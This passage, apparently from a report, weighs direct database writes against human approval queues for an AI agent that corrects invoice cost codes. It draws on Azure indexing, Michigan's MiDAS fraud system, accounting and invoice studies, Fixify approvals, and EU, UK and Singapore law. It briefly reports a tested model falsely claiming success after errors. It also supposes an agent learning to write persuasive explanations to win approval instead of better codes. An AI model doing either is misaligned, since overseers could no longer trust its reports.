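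Regular checking can greatly reduce the number of wrong corrections left in the records. At 50 wrong corrections a day, the invoice agent adds 1,000 in a 20-day month. If nobody fixes any and each one leads to an average of 0.1 more every month, the records will contain about 21,400 after a year, compared with 12,000 if they led to no others. If staff find and fix 90% of them at each month end, only about 110 will remain after each close.

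### Writes outside the intended scope

An agent meant to correct only cost codes might change an amount, edit a supplier's bank details or work on another subsidiary's invoices. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of agents damaging files in ordinary use. Permissions can prevent many unwanted writes, but not a permitted change to the wrong record.

Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, tested this in business software that serves several client organisations. They put a model through 25 trials covering seven kinds of failure, such as unauthorised actions, malformed requests and confusion between similar records. One version had all their controls, and the other had selected safety layers switched off.

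The software's own permission and scope checks stopped most of the unsafe actions even without the added controls. But two writes to the wrong record passed every check, because the user had permission to make that kind of change and the request was well formed. The invoice agent could make the same mistake if it confused Smith Plumbing with Smith Plumbing Supplies, and the invoice, the code and the permission would all be valid. In Sohail and Haider's remedy, the software returns a list of possible matches when a name is ambiguous and asks for confirmation before it changes anything.

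The version with full controls completed 23 of the 25 tasks and took no unsafe actions, while the other version completed only 17. Specific error messages helped the model fix its requests, but after generic errors it kept retrying or falsely claimed success. In this test, the controls made the agent more useful as well as safer. Both versions were 13 to 18 times as fast as working by hand.

The researchers tested their own system, and finding no unsafe actions in only 25 trials is compatible with a true rate as high as about 11%. They point out that some of their protections, such as hiding actions the user isn't allowed to take, run in ordinary code and don't depend on how the model behaves. That is a good reason to use those protections, but they don't cover the model's choice between two similar suppliers.

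### Writes that trigger something else

Suppose the plumber's $640 invoice is on hold because its cost code no longer exists. The agent supplies a valid code, the hold clears, and that night's payment run sends the money. The next morning a clerk finds that the invoice duplicated one the company had already paid. She can restore the old code in seconds, but the company has to ask the plumber to return the $640.

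Reports create the same problem, because a revert corrects the company's own records but not the copy that a bank or tax office has already received. The team should therefore find out what each field triggers before it lets the agent write to it. In this case, the accounting system could keep the hold after an agent's correction until a person releases it. The agent would still fix the code at once, and mistakes would remain easy to undo.

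### Safeguards in the order they act

No single safeguard deals with all four failures. The table lists eight in the order in which they come into use.

| Safeguard | What it mainly limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Writes outside the intended scope | Wrong changes to fields the agent may edit |
| Fixed set of allowed actions | Unplanned kinds of change, including payments | An allowed action on the wrong invoice |
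| Checks before writing | Invalid or outdated changes, and faults that show up in a trial run | A valid code that is wrong for the bill |
| Caps on number and amount | One fault repeated across many records | Errors that stay below the cap |
| Stored previous value | The cost of repairing any record | Payments, and later entries based on the error |
| Checks after writing | Repeated faults and errors that later work could build on | Errors with no measurable effect |
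| Automatic revert | The time that a detected error stays in the records | Undetected errors and outside actions |
| Stop switch | Further harm from a known fault | Harm already done |

For the invoice agent, narrow permissions might let its account change the cost code on unpaid invoices in open months and nothing else. A fixed set of actions restricts the agent further by replacing general database access with one command that takes an invoice number, the old code, the new code and a reason. Under Sohail and Haider's design, the business application defines each command, checks the request against its own rules and makes the change itself, so the model never writes to the database directly.

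Checks before writing can include a trial run, as well as confirming that the code, month and invoice version are still valid. *AIM* (Yadav, Valluri and Zaït, 2023) describes a system at Meta that manages indexes, which help a database find data quickly. The system first builds proposed indexes on a copy of the database to test whether they improve at least one query, or request for data, without increasing the computing work for any query by more than a set percentage. An invoice team could similarly run a new rule over last month's invoices, once people have confirmed their codes, and reject it if it would do much worse for any type of supplier. That would probably have exposed the building-trade rule before it reached a live record.

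A cap has to count something that the error increases. A cap on total corrections wouldn't stop the building-trade rule, because the total stays at 1,000 a day. Suppose the building repairs code normally receives 40 corrections a day and now receives 240. A cap of 80 on that code would stop further writes to it a third of the way through the first day, after about 67 wrong corrections and $4,000 of harm. The cap would sometimes stop good corrections too, such as those that follow a storm, but the agent could send these to the queue. A cap on the amount of each invoice protects against a few expensive mistakes, but a team also needs a cap on the total amount per day, because many small errors can add up.

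Before each write, the system should store the old code, along with the rule and agent version that produced the new code. Staff can then find all 600 corrections from a bad rule and reverse them together. If staff time accounts for $40 of the $60 cost of a wrong correction, and a group revert cuts that $40 to $5, the three-day fault costs $15,000 instead of $36,000. The system should restore the old code only where the agent's code is still in place, because otherwise it could erase a colleague's later change. If the month has already closed, accountants will usually need to post a new entry that reverses the old one, because other people have already relied on the closed figures.

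Wrong cost codes are hard to catch after they have been written. Moving $640 from one expense account to another leaves total spending, the supplier's balance and the bank balance unchanged, so the totals that accountants use to check the books still agree. The team has to look for indirect signs, such as a department that suddenly exceeds its budget or corrections that staff keep undoing.

Automatic revert depends on those signs. As with rejecting a proposal, it is worthwhile when more than about 12% of the corrections it undoes are wrong, so a fairly crude warning is good enough to act on. As with expired proposals, the agent needs a record of reverted corrections so that it doesn't repeat them.

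A stop switch works best when the software checks it before every write and the agent can't change it. Brent Ozar's *What does Azure SQL DB Automatic Index Tuning actually do, and when?* records the changes that Microsoft's indexing service makes. The service's script checks that automatic tuning is still on before it creates an index. If the invoice agent checked its switch only at the start of an overnight batch, someone who turned the agent off at midnight could still find hundreds of new corrections in the morning.

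### Azure SQL Database's automatic indexing

Azure SQL Database, which Microsoft runs for customers in its cloud, is a useful case to examine in full because customers can choose between a recommendation queue and direct writes for the same kind of change, such as adding an index. An index speeds up some queries, much as a book's index saves a reader from searching every page, but it takes up space and adds work whenever the data changes. Although the service isn't a language-model agent, it too can make a change that looks helpful beforehand but makes things worse.

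Das, Grbic and colleagues (2019) report in *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* that the automatic indexing service made recommendations for every database in Azure SQL Database and applied them automatically for "a large fraction". They also report that it significantly improved the performance of hundreds of thousands of databases. They built the service, so this is Microsoft's account of its own product.

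Reviewing every recommendation would be impractical for some customers. Microsoft's *Artificial intelligence tunes Azure SQL Databases* describes SnelStart, a business-software firm that used automatic tuning across 28,000 databases. Previously, SnelStart couldn't tune each database separately, and using one design for every customer left the databases with too many indexes. If each database produced one recommendation a week and each review took three minutes, SnelStart would need 40 full-time reviewers.

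The service tests its changes after making them. *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018) describes how this worked at the time. The service needed at least nine hours of data before it could recommend an index, and 12 hours of query history as a baseline. It waited for a quiet period to create the index, then compared the affected queries' processor time before and after. It couldn't predict how much an index would slow down changes to the data, but it monitored the slowdown once the index existed. If performance got worse, it dropped the index. Monitoring lasted up to three days, or until the service had analysed all the relevant work.

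Microsoft's current documentation describes much the same process. The test takes 30 minutes to 72 hours, and rarely used queries take the longest. The service reverts a change if it finds no significant improvement, and does so immediately if it detects a slowdown. Other safeguards act earlier. For example, the service doesn't recommend an index that would fill more than 90% of the available space, and it can temporarily disable automatic tuning to protect a customer's work.

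About 11% of the indexes that the service created automatically had to be removed because they slowed queries down, according to a figure cited in *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning* by Wu, Dutt and colleagues. That is a high failure rate for a mature system with access to detailed performance data. The main reason is that a database has to estimate how it will run a query with a new index before the index exists. If it estimates that a step will produce a handful of rows and the step produces millions, a method that looked fast can be very slow.

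Wu and colleagues also tested 14 sets of queries, ten of them from real customers. When they tuned each of the 724 queries once, 46 became significantly slower, but the total running time fell by 47%. When they added indexes one at a time for one customer's queries, only 20 of the 140 steps caused a significant slowdown, yet the total running time rose from 8.7 hours to 13.3. The success rate of the changes was a poor guide to their total effect, as it can be with wrong cost codes. Most of the serious slowdowns came from a few patterns, so a check that recognises those patterns could stop many bad indexes before anyone creates them.

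Customers who approve recommendations through Azure's website still get the automatic test and revert, according to *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database*. If they run the recommended command themselves in T-SQL, the database's own language, they get neither. A change approved by a person can therefore have less protection than a direct write. The invoice team can avoid this by sending approved corrections through the same software as automatic ones, with the same stored values and later checks.

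Microsoft has also become more cautious about what it turns on by default. In *Automatic tuning will be a new default*, Microsoft announced that automatic tuning would be on by default from January 2018. Azure SQL Database now leaves index creation and removal off by default, although Microsoft turns creation on for databases in Fabric, its data-analysis platform. The option that remains on by default in Azure SQL Database returns a slowed query to an earlier, faster method, which is a more limited change.

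### Why an index is easier to undo than a ledger entry

An index affects how quickly a database finds an answer, but not what the answer is. If the service creates a bad index, queries run slowly until the service drops it, and the data stays the same. A wrong cost code changes the answer, and a manager may cut the repairs budget because of it before anyone restores the correct code.

The service can also measure whether an index worked, because many of the same queries run again within hours and it records the processor time of each. A changed cost code gets no comparable check. Someone has to read the bill and know what the code covers, and the error may not be noticed until month end or an audit. Microsoft keeps its history of automatic changes for 21 days unless the customer arranges longer storage. That is long enough for a three-day test but too short for an invoice team that closes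 its books once a month.

These differences affect how many mistakes each system can tolerate. If the invoice agent were wrong 11% of the time, direct writing would earn only 52 cents per correction. If software could detect and revert each wrong correction for $5, the agent would earn $6.57 per correction at the same error rate, more than it earns now at 95% accuracy.

Even Azure's test has gaps that matter more in accounting. In 2018 the service didn't review an index's performance after the test ended, so it could miss an index that slowed down only a monthly report. The invoice team faces the same risk if it stops checking corrections after three days. The team could check again just before the month closes, while it can still change the codes without posting new entries.

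## What happened in back offices that used each design

Microsoft's indexing service can find out within three days whether a change was a mistake, while Michigan's unemployment agency took almost four years to count the mistakes in its fraud decisions. The agency's count allows a rough comparison of the two designs because the same computer system decided some cases alone and passed others to an investigator.

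### Michigan's fraud decisions

The MiDAS system looked for people who had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. It followed fixed rules, so it had little in common with a modern language-model agent. In some cases its finding stood without human review, much like a direct write. In others it opened the case and an investigator took it further, which resembles a recommendation queue.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, and later reviewed the decisions made since October 2013. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed.

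| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The investigators' cases held up much better, but the 41-point gap doesn't measure how much the investigators helped, because nobody assigned the cases at random. If the computer sent them the cases with conflicting evidence, they had the harder ones, and the gap understates their effect. If it sent them the cases with the fullest files, those findings might have held up better whoever made them.

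The review also left out 4,955 cases that claimants had already taken through the appeals process. Even if the outcomes of those appeals had narrowed the gap between the two rates as much as possible, the gap would still be about 30 points.

More seriously, the agency judged old decisions by a new standard. Employers had reported wages by the quarter, but people claim benefits by the week. A worker might earn $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job, and claim benefits for the other seven. Those wages average $500 a week over the whole quarter, so the worker seems to have been earning throughout the claim. The agency treated such averages as grounds for a fraud finding until the US Department of Labor disallowed the practice.

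Staff as well as the computer had used these wage averages. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017), covered the first 14,454 cases with some staff involvement. The agency had reversed 6,872 of them and attributed 72% of those reversals to averaged wages. If it had let the findings in that 72% stand, the reversal rate would have been about 13% instead of 47.5%.

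A reviewer who follows the same faulty rule as the machine offers little protection. Suppose the invoice team's coding handbook also contained the rule that sends every building trade's bill to building repairs. The three reviewers would approve all of the roughly 84 bad proposals they see each day. The three-day fault would then cost about $15,000, compared with $6,000 if they caught 60% of the bad proposals. Eight reviewers, enough to check every proposal, would let through the full $36,000 of damage, and the company would still pay their wages.

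Even a careful decision can be reversed. In the interim report, 15% of reversals followed new information from the claimant, and another 7.5% followed information that reached the agency after its decision. An investigator could have obtained some of this information by asking the claimant first, but a reviewer who sees only the file couldn't. The agency found no overpayment in just 5% of the reversals.

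According to the final report, most of the people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had been overpaid but hadn't meant to defraud anyone. An invoice agent can similarly misjudge intent when it correctly notices that a cost code is unusual but wrongly concludes that the clerk chose it by accident.

The two reports also count the cases differently. The interim report described about 28,000 cases with staff involvement, while the final report listed 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. The 72% is still good evidence that people repeated the computer's error, but it may not be the exact share for the 22,589 cases.

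Reversing a finding didn't undo the harm it had caused. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* describes people who lost their homes, their tax refunds or part of their wages. The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million in 2017, and a 2024 settlement gave about 3,000 people another $20 million. But the interim report found that a refund was due in only 13% of the reversed cases. In the others, no refund was due, often because the agency had never collected the penalty.

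Carr also gives the system's error rate as 93%, but that figure comes from a January 2017 newspaper article. The agency finished its review seven months later, so 85% is the better figure for the computer-only cases.

### Accountants who work with AI suggestions

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT have studied a more modern arrangement, in which AI software suggests how to classify a transaction and gives a confidence score, and the accountant can choose a different category. This is closer to a recommendation queue than to direct write access. Choi and Xie surveyed 277 accountants in November 2024 and March 2025. Working with a company that sells AI accounting software, they also analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms.

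The blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) quotes the main results. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who didn't. Extensive users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about 3.5 fewer hours in a 40-hour week. AI users closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner, which would cut the average from nearly 22 days after month end to about 14.

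A similar saving would not clear the invoice team's queue. The three reviewers fall 2,900 proposals behind every week, and if each gained 3.5 hours a week and spent all of it on review, together they would get through only another 210. Closing the books sooner would also leave less time for a correction to reach the accounts before the close.

The differences between users and non-users may have causes other than AI. Choi and Xie note in the registration of a related trial, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), that the accounting firms in their study had chosen to use AI. A well-run firm may adopt new software early and also close its books quickly. Nearly all the accountants in the survey used the partner company's software or worked for the company. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, only about a tenth of them used AI in their daily routines,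 which is fewer than 30 people.

The study also measured the detail of firms' records more directly than their accuracy. AI use was associated with a 12% increase in the number of different accounts that firms used to classify transactions. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) gives the example of splitting payroll into bonuses, benefits and meals. More detail is useful if the entries are right. But if the invoice agent moved the water cooler expense to a wrong code that nobody else had used that month, the records would become more detailed and less accurate.

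A small pilot experiment provides better evidence on accuracy. Choi and Xie randomly gave some participants AI help, and they classified transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. The result supports using AI for this work, but it doesn't show whether the AI should have written its answers directly, because the experiment compared help with no help.

The study's most useful findings for the invoice team are about when accountants changed the AI's suggestions. Experienced accountants did so more often when the AI's confidence was low. Less experienced accountants sometimes relied on the AI even when its confidence was low, and at other times made too little use of good suggestions, according to passages of the study quoted by CFO Dive, a trade publication for finance executives. As a result, the experienced accountants gained more from the software.

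More experienced accountants also used AI for different tasks. For each standard deviation of additional experience, accountants used AI 6% more to classify transactions and 3% less for accruals, which record costs or income in the period they belong to, before any money changes hands. The experienced staff seem to have handed over the routine work and kept more of the judgement for themselves.

Even so, MIT Sloan reports that accountants in general tended to follow the AI on uncertain transactions for which it suggested diverging categories. This is compatible with the finding about experience, because senior staff can step in more often than junior staff but still too rarely. A low confidence score on the screen is therefore a weak safeguard by itself. In the survey, 62% of accountants said they were concerned about errors in AI-generated reporting, so many of those who followed uncertain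 suggestions probably knew the software could be wrong.

The invoice team could send its uncertain proposals to its most experienced clerk. Suppose 140 of a day's proposals have low confidence scores, a full load for one reviewer, and 30 of them are wrong. A junior clerk who catches 30% of the errors would stop 9, and a senior clerk who catches 80% would stop 24. The 15 additional errors the senior clerk stops would have cost the company $900, several times that clerk's daily wage. These catch rates are invented, but the team could measure the real ones by planting errors and recording who reviewed each one.

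### Invoices with and without human corrections

Gosmar and Zenezini (2026), in *MADP*, measured how much human corrections added in a system that reads invoices and similar documents. The system identifies the supplier, separates documents that arrived in one file, and converts each page to structured text. A language model then extracts the required details, and fixed checks confirm, for example, that the subtotal and tax add up to the total. A person reviews any document that fails a check or has a confidence score below a threshold, usually set between 80% and 90%. The rest can go through without a detailed check, so this system uses the design in which people see only the exceptions.

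The researchers tested successive versions of the system on 100 documents, five from each of 20 combinations of supplier and document type. They counted a document as correct only if every required field was right.

| Version | Documents entirely correct |
|---|---|
| Language model reads the PDF directly | 60% |
| With supplier identification, splitting and structured text | 90% |
| With automatic checks as well | 92.5% |
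| With human corrections as well | 98.5% |

Better software produced most of the improvement, and human corrections then reduced the remaining wrong documents by 80%, from 7.5 per 100 to 1.5. People may have caught less than 80% of the errors themselves, because the system also uses each correction to improve its instructions and may then have read some later documents correctly the first time.

The sample is also small. With 100 documents, a measured error rate of 7.5% is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 14%, and a measured rate of 1.5% with a true rate of up to about 6%. Testing both versions on the same documents makes the improvement more convincing than those overlapping ranges suggest. But the sample gave every type of document equal weight, so an office that receives most of its invoices from a few suppliers could get quite different results.

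Human review looks cheap here, at about 50 cents per flagged document. Reviewers earning $40 an hour spent an average of about 45 seconds on each one, compared with about two minutes to process a document by hand. Even reviewing all 100 documents would have cost $50 and prevented six wrong ones, so it would have been worthwhile if a wrong document cost more than about $8. The break-even cost in the invoice example is $74, mainly because that agent makes fewer errors, each review takes three minutes, and reviewers miss more of the errors.

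The tasks account for some of the difference, because a reviewer can compare two totals at a glance but can't check a cost code that way.

The AI system processed 926 of the 955 documents that the company received up to January 2026, which Gosmar and Zenezini call a 97% automation rate. The other 29 went to older text-recognition software or a manual portal, and the researchers excluded them from the accuracy test. The AI system includes the screen where people correct its work, so the 97% is not the share of documents that people never had to handle. The 70% reduction in staff is a projection for an office with 100,000 invoices a year, not a measured saving. Gosmar is head of AI at Tesisquare, an Italian software company, so he is not an independent judge of systems like this one.

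When a person corrects an error, the system applies the correction to similar documents still waiting in the queue. This saves reviewers from fixing the same mistake repeatedly, but it calls for caution in any queue because a wrong correction would spread too. If a clerk wrongly moved one water cooler to building repairs, the agent could do the same to every other water cooler in the queue. The invoice team could have a second person approve any correction that would affect more than a few invoices.

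*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) estimates how much of the work could go through without review. In a laboratory test, not a deployment, the researchers ran software on collections of financial documents and calculated the share of fields it could approve alone while keeping errors among those fields below a chosen limit.

| Collection of documents | Errors limited to 5% | Errors limited to 10% | Errors limited to 20% |
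|---|---|---|---|
| DocILE | 28.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% |
| FATURA | 68.4% | 72.3% | 81.6% |

These results are for the best method, which combined several kinds of evidence and the output of two AI models. With either model's baseline method, the software could approve less than 2% of fields at the 5% limit, so the amount of work that needs no review depends heavily on how well the software can distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. It also depends on the documents, since the best method could approve more than twice as many fields in one collection as in the other at the same limit. The invoice team therefore can't assume that another company's automation rate would apply to its own suppliers.

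### Approvals in IT support

Fixify sells software that handles requests to IT departments, such as giving an employee access to a program. Its AI agents draw up plans, and analysts decide whether each proposed action should run. Fixify (2026) published figures from more than 40 customers, covering 17,929 plans and 147,351 actions between March and June 2026. These figures come from the vendor and describe companies that had already bought its product.

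Over those four months, the share of proposed actions that analysts rejected fell from 27% to 16%. The AI's share of all actions carried out rose from 23% to 41%, according to Techstrong IT, a trade publication that described the full report. Analysts carried out the rest, so the 41% is not an approval rate.

Fixify interprets the two trends as a sign that the agents' proposals had come closer to what analysts would approve. That may be right, since the plans became simpler over the period, and the median fell from 18 steps to 13. Fixify also says that changes in the mix of requests don't explain the pattern. But the rejection rate would also fall if analysts checked less carefully.

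The table shows two ways the rejection rate could fall from 27% to 16%, assuming analysts always reject 10% of correct proposals by mistake.

| Situation | Wrong proposals per 1,000 | Catch rate | Rejected per 1,000 | Wrong proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 240 | 80% | About 270 | 48 |
| June, if the agent improved | 90 | 80% | About 160 | 18 |
| June, if analysts relaxed | 240 | 35% | About 160 | 156 |

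Fixify's rejection figures are consistent with both the first version of June, in which far fewer wrong actions go ahead than in March, and the second, in which more than three times as many do.

Fixify also presents each approval or rejection as training for the AI. An agent trained this way learns what analysts accept, which may not be what is right. If the invoice team's reviewers rarely open the bill, for example, an agent trained on their decisions could learn to write convincing explanations without choosing better codes.

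The failure figures are more direct evidence that approval doesn't guarantee a good result. Of 52,689 attempts to run an automated step, 9.6% failed. Analysts had the final say on what ran, so they had presumably approved most of those steps. The failure rate was 18.5% for work on employees joining or leaving a company, and 13.5% for identity and access management.

Nearly half of the failures occurred because the agent couldn't find the account or other item it was meant to change, and another 29% involved invalid input. Fixify attributes about three-quarters of failures to bad data rather than the AI. This is partly fair, since an agent can't update an account that someone has already deleted, and in some cases somebody had already made the change. But the agent may be at fault if it looks for the wrong account or supplies invalid input. Software could check for many of these problems before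 asking an analyst to approve the step.

Failed steps are also easier to count than other mistakes, because the system reports an error. If an agent gave the wrong employee access to a program, the step would succeed and the log would show an approved, completed action. The same would happen if an agent put the wrong cost code on an invoice.

### The evidence side by side

| Setting | Design | Outcome measured | Result | Main weakness |
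|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment fraud cases, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency | Computer alone, or computer followed by an investigator | Findings that the agency later reversed | 85% for the computer alone, 44% with an investigator | No random assignment, and a disputed rule affected many findings |
| Accounting at small and medium-sized firms, Choi and Xie | AI suggests and accountants decide | Clients, working time, speed and detail of accounts | 55% more clients a week and a close 7.5 days sooner | Firms chose to use AI, and the field results don't measure accuracy |
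| Invoices and similar documents, Gosmar and Zenezini | People review the exceptions | Documents with every required field right | 92.5% without human corrections, 98.5% with them | Only 100 documents, and a lead researcher from the industry |
| IT support requests, Fixify | Analysts approve or reject each action | Rejected actions | Down from 27% to 16% in four months | A vendor's figures, with no measure of whether approvals were right |

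None of these studies randomly assigned back-office work to a recommendation queue or to direct writes. Choi and Xie's experiment randomised whether participants had AI help. *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, a registered trial by researchers at Boston University and the BCG Henderson Institute, randomises whether HR and finance professionals are told that an assistant is an AI tool, a human employee or an "AI employee" before they check documents with planted errors. The trial could show whether the description affects how many errors they find, but it can't compare the two designs because every participant acts as a reviewer.

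The invoice team could run the missing comparison itself. For a month, it would randomly assign half of its suppliers to the queue and half to direct writes. Someone who didn't know which design had handled each invoice would then recheck a random sample from each half. The team should assign whole suppliers rather than single invoices, because otherwise a wrong direct write on one invoice could lead to a wrong proposal on the supplier's next one, and that error would be counted against the queue.

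If direct writing leaves 5% of corrections wrong and the queue leaves 2%, as in the example, the team would need to recheck about 600 corrections from each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At three minutes each, that is 60 hours, or $2,400. The team would need a larger sample if the errors were concentrated among a few suppliers, which is likely when an agent learns from past bills. The team should also count the proposals that reviewers never reached and the correct ones they rejected, since a queue that changes very little will put very few wrong codes into the records.

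## Where law or internal controls require a person

The accounts-payable team can randomise suppliers between the two designs only if it is allowed to use direct writes. Some corrections require a person by law or under the company's own financial controls, regardless of costs and catch rates. To identify these corrections, the team can check how changing each field the agent would edit affects people. It should then ask the finance controller and the external auditor which approvals the company has promised to carry out.

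The main legal limits apply to decisions about people. Moving the plumber's $640 to building repairs is not a decision about him, even if he is a sole trader and his invoices contain personal data. Suppose an agent at a benefits office corrects a claimant's recorded earnings from zero to $500 a week. This also changes only one field, but it stops the claimant's payments. A correction to a borrower's payment history or an employee's attendance record can do similar harm.

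### Automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treats the article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

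An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. An agent can therefore sometimes lawfully write decisions about people directly, with a human available afterwards. The conditions are tighter for sensitive data, such as health records.

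The CJEU's leading judgment on Article 22, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as trade secrets and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

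The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Otherwise, the court reasoned, applicants could be left without an explanation of the score, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to give one and the bank generally couldn't.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment as covering banks whose staff take part in decisions but follow the score almost every time. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, stresses that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks behaved. The judgment doesn't set a percentage above which reliance on the score becomes too strong.

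### A queue whose reviewers approve nearly everything

The court's concern in SCHUFA about a gap applies less directly to a benefits office that runs both the agent and the queue, because the office can explain the agent's proposals itself. But the EU's data-protection authorities, in guidelines revised in 2018, say that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The law may therefore treat a queue in which people approve by reflex as direct write access.

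The overall approval rate is a poor test of this. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 corrections to claimants' records, of which 100 reduce payments and 900 don't affect them. In one office, staff reject 30 of the reductions and approve the rest of the proposals. In another, they reject 30 of the corrections that don't affect payments and approve the rest. Both offices approve 97% of proposals, but staff approve 70% of the reductions in the first office and 100% in the second.

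The office that approves every reduction looks much more like the banks in the SCHUFA case, though all 100 reductions might be right. The office would need evidence that reviewers open the files and stop bad reductions to defend its queue, such as results from tests with known errors planted in it.

A slow queue can also cause problems under the GDPR, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. An office that leaves a known error in a claimant's record for 28 working days while the correction waits for review may have trouble meeting that duty. In the meantime, the office could flag the record as disputed and pause any payment decision.

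### The UK's looser rule

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. An organisation may now make most significant decisions automatically if it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

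UK law treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, so a decision that a reviewer approves without looking is still solely automated. A benefits office whose reviewers approve decisions this way may be making prohibited decisions in the EU. In the UK, it would often be acting lawfully as long as it provided the required safeguards, but it might neglect them if it wrongly believed that its reviewers made the decisions.

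### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. These include many systems for deciding whether to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits, for assessing creditworthiness, and for hiring, promoting or dismissing staff. An agent that only corrects cost codes isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A system that performs only a narrow procedural task can also fall outside the high-risk rules, unless it profiles people.

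The provider must build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output beforehand. The main exception is remote biometric identification, for which two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

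If staff can stop an agent with direct write access and revert its changes, its use might comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR.

Under an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, the high-risk duties will start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

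### Michigan's ban on unverified fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped letting its computer decide fraud cases alone and began requiring trained staff to review every potential case. A state law then barred the agency from finding fraud without human verification, as Associated Press (2017) reported. The law also reduced the period for pursuing fraud from six years to three.

A court agreement added details that the verification rule lacked. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email, delay collection during an appeal, and make sure it could match employers' wage records to particular weeks. A lawyer for claimants had complained that the old system sent questions to online accounts that people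 had no reason to check once they stopped receiving benefits.

An investigator who relied on averaged wages, as many had, could satisfy the verification law and still accuse an innocent person. With weekly wage records, the investigator can find the error, and a letter gives the claimant a chance to point it out.

### Singapore's guidance for financial firms

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, so they would cover the invoice team if it worked for a Singapore bank. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that institutions should meet the expectations on governance and risk assessment from October 2027, and those on controls, such as testing and human oversight,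 by October 2028.

The guidelines match controls to risk and don't prescribe one design. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, an institution should consider how much autonomy a system has and what would happen if it performed badly. Basic policies are enough for low-impact uses such as proofreading emails, while credit and insurance decisions need stricter controls. The institution also remains accountable for AI it buys from suppliers.

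More specific advice on agents may follow, since MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what they need. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, is for organisations in general and covers limits on agents' permissions and how to design meaningful human oversight.

### Separation of duties

For cost codes, the company's own controls are usually stricter than the law. Separation of duties means that whoever prepares an entry doesn't also approve it. A clerk who could create a supplier, enter its bills and approve them could pay herself through a fake company. When the company divides those jobs, fraud generally takes two people, and the approver may also notice an honest mistake.

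Laws rarely specify who must approve a change of cost code. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, requires the managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, but companies design most of those controls themselves. If a company has told its auditor that a second person approves every correction, an agent that makes corrections without that approval breaks the control, even when its codes are right.

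A queue fits this rule well because the agent prepares the entry and a reviewer approves it. The separation fails if the reviewer can also edit the agent's instructions, since she could make it propose an entry she wants to approve. It also weakens when a reviewer replaces the agent's code with her own, because she has prepared the entry herself. If reviewers did that for all 30 wrong proposals they stop each day, having a second person review the replacements at $2 each would cost $60 a day.

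The team should check the policy's wording. Suppose it requires approval only for corrections above $5,000, which make up 100 of the 1,000 daily corrections. Reviewing them takes five hours a day, and at the example's average values the team earns about $43 a day less than with direct writing. The true loss is probably smaller, because mistakes on large invoices tend to cost more. If the policy covers every correction, the team needs eight reviewers and earns about $670 a day less.

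A required approval can be worth having even if it costs more than its corrections save. The opinion article on oversight in The Business Times argues that a checkpoint may still be necessary for audit or accountability even when people rarely intervene, provided the bank can explain which risk the checkpoint controls.

### Can software be the approver?

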